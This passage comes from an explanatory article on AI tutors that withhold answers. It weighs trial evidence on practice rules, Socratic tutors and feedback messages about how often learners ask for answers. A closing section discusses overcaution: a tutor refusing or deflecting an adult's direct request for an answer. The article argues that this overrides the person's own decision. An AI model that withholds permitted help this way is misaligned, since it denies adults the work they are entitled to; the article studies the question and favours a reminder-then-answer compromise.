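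The three-in-a-row rule made pupils practise more. Among those without the AI tutor, it added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three in a row by 29 percentage points. It did not improve their scores a week later. Part of the reason may be that pupils can reach three in a row by luck. A pupil with a 50% chance of getting each question right has about a 51% chance of doing so somewhere in the first ten.

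Among pupils under the rule, those with the AI tutor were correct 8.5 percentage points more often on their next attempt after a mistake, but they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a right answer. This comparison covers only pupils who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them, so the two groups may not be comparable.

On the test, 40.2% of the pupils who had both the rule and the tutor correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. Walker and colleagues call this gain significant, but its p-value of 0.065 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The gain is also small, about 0.06 SD, though a single lesson could hardly be expected to do much more. Practice without the rule or the tutor raised scores on this kind of question by only about 4 points.

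An optional tutor that withholds answers may get little use. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils mostly sent it bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. Asher and colleagues report that pupils used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and that it raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. A tutor that steps in after each mistake, as NUMI's did, at least reaches pupils who would never ask for help.

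Most of these learners used a tutor for an hour or two, but 66 students in a graduate course on mobile robotics used one of two tutors for six weeks. One tutor asked Socratic questions, and the other helped students write better prompts. The two groups did about equally well on their tasks, but the Socratic group learned more in the later sessions. In a three-week project afterwards, 52 students worked with an unrestricted model, and those from the Socratic group more often asked it to help them understand. Students may therefore keep the habits they form with a restrictive tutor after they stop using it. However, the students found the Socratic tutor less efficient, and a newcomer who was free to quit might have stopped using it before the later sessions.

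### Telling learners how much they delegate

Maier and colleagues left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise fraction arithmetic and then take a six-problem test without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

Some participants also got a short message after each practice problem. The message described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned more points for using less help: 10 for a correct answer with general guidance or no help, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full answer.

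| Condition | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

People who got the messages asked for fewer answers than those who had an assistant but no messages, and scored about 5 points higher. The messages seem to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next in 70% of cases without the messages and 56% with them.

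The evidence for both effects is borderline. Maier and colleagues got p-values of 0.026 and 0.030 from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would put both slightly above 0.05. People who received the messages did only about as well as those who had no AI. The messages may have prevented a small loss, but they did not make the assistant a better way to learn fractions than practising alone.

The points had no clear effect on requests for answers or on test scores. They made people use the assistant less for everything, even though asking for guidance didn't affect their points. A newcomer who resolves to use AI less may likewise give up useful explanations along with the answers.

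Access to the assistant did not clearly lower scores in this trial, unlike access to the ordinary chatbot in Turkey. This may be partly because people had to ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever did. Most of the Turkish pupils' conversations with the chatbot included a request for a solution. But adults relearning fractions also differ from pupils meeting new material, and a small loss could have gone undetected.

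### When an adult asks for the answer

A school can decide that its pupils should practise, but an adult who asks for an answer has usually decided what they need, and responding with a question overrides that decision. They may be checking a result they have already worked out, or need one step from a field they don't intend to learn. The machine-learning researcher reading about gravitational waves, for example, had no reason to derive the templates herself.

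Withholding answers can also make a tutor less effective. Cao's students learned more when they saw the answer and its explanation immediately. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Other learners get around the restriction, and a newcomer who does so by switching to an ordinary chatbot loses the tutor's hints.

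The case for holding back the answer is that people are poor judges of how much less they learn when they are given it. The Turkish pupils did not notice that they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used the chatbot. Newcomers may be even worse judges, because they don't yet know which steps teach the most. A person can also have two goals that conflict, such as learning statistics this year and finishing tonight's analysis. A model that always helps with the more immediate goal may never help with the other.

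In Maier's trial, each additional 10 percentage points in the share of problems for which people asked for the answer went with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. This is weaker support for withholding answers than it looks, because people who were bad at fractions had more reason to ask, and adjusting for their confidence would remove only part of that difference.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when it is unclear why the person is asking. A short question about whether they want to learn the method or only need the result would often settle it, but being asked every time would soon become annoying. Learners can instead state their purpose in advance. Someone new to statistics might tell the model to explain any formula on request, but to interpret a result only after they have tried to do so themselves. Because the learner chose this rule, enforcing it respects their choice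 as well as protecting their learning.

The difficulty comes later, when the same person is tired and tells the model to forget the rule. Refusing would treat an adult like the pupil in OpenAI's example, but giving in at once would defeat the rule's purpose. Maier's messages suggest a compromise, where the model reminds the person what they wanted to practise, then gives the answer if they still ask for it. Researchers could test this by letting adult learners set their own rule, randomly varying how firmly the tutor keeps to it, and measuring what the learners can do without the tutor a month later and how many stopped using it.
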